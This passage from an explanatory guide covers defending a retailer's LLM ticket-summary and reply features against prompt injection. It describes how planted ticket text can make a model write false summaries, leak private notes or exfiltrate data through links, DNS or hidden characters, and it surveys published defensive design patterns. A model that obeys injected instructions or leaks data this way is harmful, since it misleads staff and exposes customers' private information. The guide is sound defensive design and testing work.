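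In the sixth step, code encodes the answer so that the browser displays it as plain text and doesn't run any of it. Alt and colleagues recommend this kind of encoding to stop browsers from interpreting JavaScript or formatting marks in a model's output. The page can still link to the original ticket, because code can build the link from the ticket number. Willison points out that planted text could also make the model ask the user to copy a jumbled string into another website. The length limit reduces how much data such a string could leak.

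The last step is a firewall that lets the server contact only the ticket database and the model's endpoint. It must also block unneeded DNS lookups, which Check Point used to get data out of ChatGPT's code sandbox. The firewall doesn't cover the worker's browser, so the page needs its own rule against loading anything from other sites. If an outside company hosts the model, that company still receives the text of each ticket.

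After all seven steps, a malicious customer can still make the summary state something false, such as that a manager has approved a refund, which the worker might then issue by hand. The page should therefore show the ticket beside the summary and, as Figueroa proposed for email, make clear which statements come from the customer. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. A shop can probably tolerate an occasional false summary of a blender complaint, but a hospital sorting emergencies probably can't.

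### Published designs for more capable features

The button always does the same job, so ordinary code can fetch the ticket, call the model and display the answer. A general assistant has to work out a different plan for each request. Willison's two-model pattern, which CaMeL builds on, uses a privileged model to plan and a quarantined model to read untrusted text. Ordinary software called a controller passes material between them and shows the privileged model only labels for that material, as Prompt Flow Integrity does.

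The quarantined model's output must never reach the privileged model, since it could contain a planted instruction. Willison allows one exception, for output that code can check against a fixed list, such as the ticket's category. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it. The ticket button avoids much of this difficulty because it needs only the quarantined model and the controller.

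*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including Willison's. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | As the caller, trigger any action on the list |
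| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Distort the answer for their own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Distort the text the reader returns |
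| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Distort the text the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the caller's prompt before the model writes the answer | Influence the query that the system made from the prompt |

If the retailer later wants a weekly count of complaints, a different design, map-reduce, fits well. The model assigns each ticket one of the eight categories in a separate request, and code counts the tickets in each category. Among 500 tickets, a malicious one can change its own category but not those of the other 499. If a model read all 500 together, one planted line could distort the whole report.

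### Adding a reply button

The product team now asks for a button that answers the customer. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to see why this is riskier. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
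- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The summary button has the first two properties, and letting it send replies would add the third. Meta's rule would then require a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's email-assistant example includes other options, such as reading mail only from trusted senders, but a support desk has to read tickets from strangers.

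A safe version could work like this:

1. The worker clicks "Draft reply". In a fresh request, code gives the model the customer's messages, the company's earlier replies and published help articles, but not the internal notes.
2. Code removes invisible characters and any link that doesn't lead to the company's help pages. The worker edits the draft, and the same code checks the edited version.
3. Code takes the recipient's address from the customer's record and allows no copies to anyone else. It doesn't use the ticket's reply address, which an attacker may have forged.
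4. The server saves the finished message, shows it to the worker with the address, and calculates a fingerprint of it.
5. The worker clicks "Send". The click approves that fingerprint once, for ten minutes.
6. A separate sending service calculates the fingerprint again. It sends the message only if the two match and nobody has used the approval before.

The fingerprint is

h = H(ticket, recipient, subject, body)

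where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one letter of the message changes the code, and finding another message with the same code is practically impossible. Without this check, a worker might approve one draft while the software sends another, for instance because the model had rewritten it in the meantime. The six agencies likewise recommend cryptographic signing for authorised commands.

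Leaving out the internal notes prevents a leak that a fixed plan would allow. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent defences, gives an example in which the quarantined model of a two-model agent copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Tracking where data came from, as CaMeL does, can block that reply but can miss a less direct leak. For example, the notes might record whether staff suspect fraud, and a model might read them to choose between two standard replies. Neither reply contains text from the notes, but planted text could make the choice depend on them, and the customer would then learn from the reply whether staff suspect fraud.

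The approval has to come from outside the model. NCC Group recommends a button that doesn't depend on the agent, and the agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Alt and colleagues suggest showing the user why the system proposes an action, for example by quoting the text that prompted it. A worker could then see in the reply window that a promised refund came from a line in the customer's message.

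Removing invisible characters matters because a worker can't properly review a draft that contains hidden text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful user of an email assistant could miss data hidden in non-printing characters. Even with these characters removed, a false promise can still get through if the worker doesn't read the draft.

The sending service needs a login for the mail system, but the model and the summary button don't. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. The service therefore checks the approval as well as the login.

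### Testing with a model that obeys the attacker

David C advises designers to assume that a prompt injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. Testers can apply this advice by replacing the model with a short program that outputs whatever an attacker would want, then checking that the restrictions still hold.

| What the testers try | Required result |
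|---|---|
| The stand-in asks for another customer's ticket | The server doesn't fetch it |
| It returns an image address that contains a customer's name | The page shows the address as text, and the browser requests nothing |
| It returns 10,000 characters | The server rejects the answer |
| It names a new recipient in a draft | The address on record doesn't change |
| A tester changes one letter after approval | The sending service refuses the message |
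| A tester uses an approval twice | The service refuses the second message |
| A worker requests a ticket they may not open | The server refuses |
| A program on the server looks up an outside address | The lookup fails |

Unlike an attack success rate, these results don't depend on how easily a particular model is misled, so replacing the model doesn't invalidate them. The tests cover only routes the testers thought of, so they should also record all network traffic from the server and the browser. They should include ordinary tickets too, because a server that refused everything would pass every test in the table.

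The stand-in can't show how often the real model would write a false summary. To measure this, testers need to plant instructions in sample tickets, run them through the real model and count the misleading summaries. Alt and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with all its interfaces, periodically and when someone discovers a new attack.

David C notes that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls after launch may reveal one before it succeeds. The ticket button has no tools, so any output that looks like a tool call is worth investigating. OWASP says that logging and limits on the number of requests don't prevent this kind of misuse, though they can reduce the damage.

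### Staff who turn to unapproved tools

Staff may be frustrated that the button can't answer follow-up questions, and some may paste tickets into a public chatbot instead. That would remove most of the design's protection, because the customer's data would go to a company the retailer hasn't approved, and the worker would read the answer in a product that may have memory, web access and clickable links.

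The objection is plausible, and Alt and colleagues address the risk. They advise employers to tell staff which AI applications they may use, for what purposes and with what data, and to support those rules by blocking or enabling particular services. Their advice doesn't establish how common the problem is or whether narrow features make it worse. Blocking services also can't stop staff from using their own phones.

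The retailer could collect its own evidence by comparing traffic to public chatbots before and after the launch and asking staff what they still use them for. If many want translations, the retailer can add a translation button with the same seven restrictions instead of bringing back the general assistant.

### Approvals that become automatic

Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, which he called dialog fatigue. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy its rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on app privacy notifications to warn that people who find such messages annoying may not read them.

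The reply button requires fewer approvals from the worker than an agent that needs permission for every tool call. The worker approves one message, and would have had to press "Send" anyway if they had written the reply themselves.

Reading the drafts is still dull work. If a worker reviews 40 drafts a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, they will see a harmful one about every 25 working days, after hundreds of good ones. The company could measure workers' attention by occasionally inserting a draft with an obvious mistake, such as the promise of a free oven, which the sending service would hold back even if a worker approved it. If many workers approve these test drafts, their review isn't protecting customers. The fixed recipient and the missing internal notes would still limit the damage, because neither depends on anyone's attention.

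### Permissions that grow over time

Features rarely stay as narrow as they were at launch. OWASP describes plugins that developers try out and abandon but leave available to the model. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to avoid friction and reviews its permissions only once, at launch. An attacker later uses that access to change contracts and approve payments. Both examples are illustrative and don't measure how fast permissions grow. In a real case, ChatGPT's page preview, a new function, let data out despite Lockdown Mode.

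The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend checking authorisation on every request, regularly auditing changes to privileges, and using credentials that expire when a job ends. They also say agents should never be able to change their own privileges. The retailer could add an automated check that blocks any release giving the feature permissions outside an approved list. A named person would then have to approve each addition to the list, though that person can also become careless.

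Many requests for more access can be met without giving the model a new tool. If staff want the summary to include the delivery date, code can look up the order attached to the ticket and add the date to the text the model receives. The model still can't look up anyone else's order.
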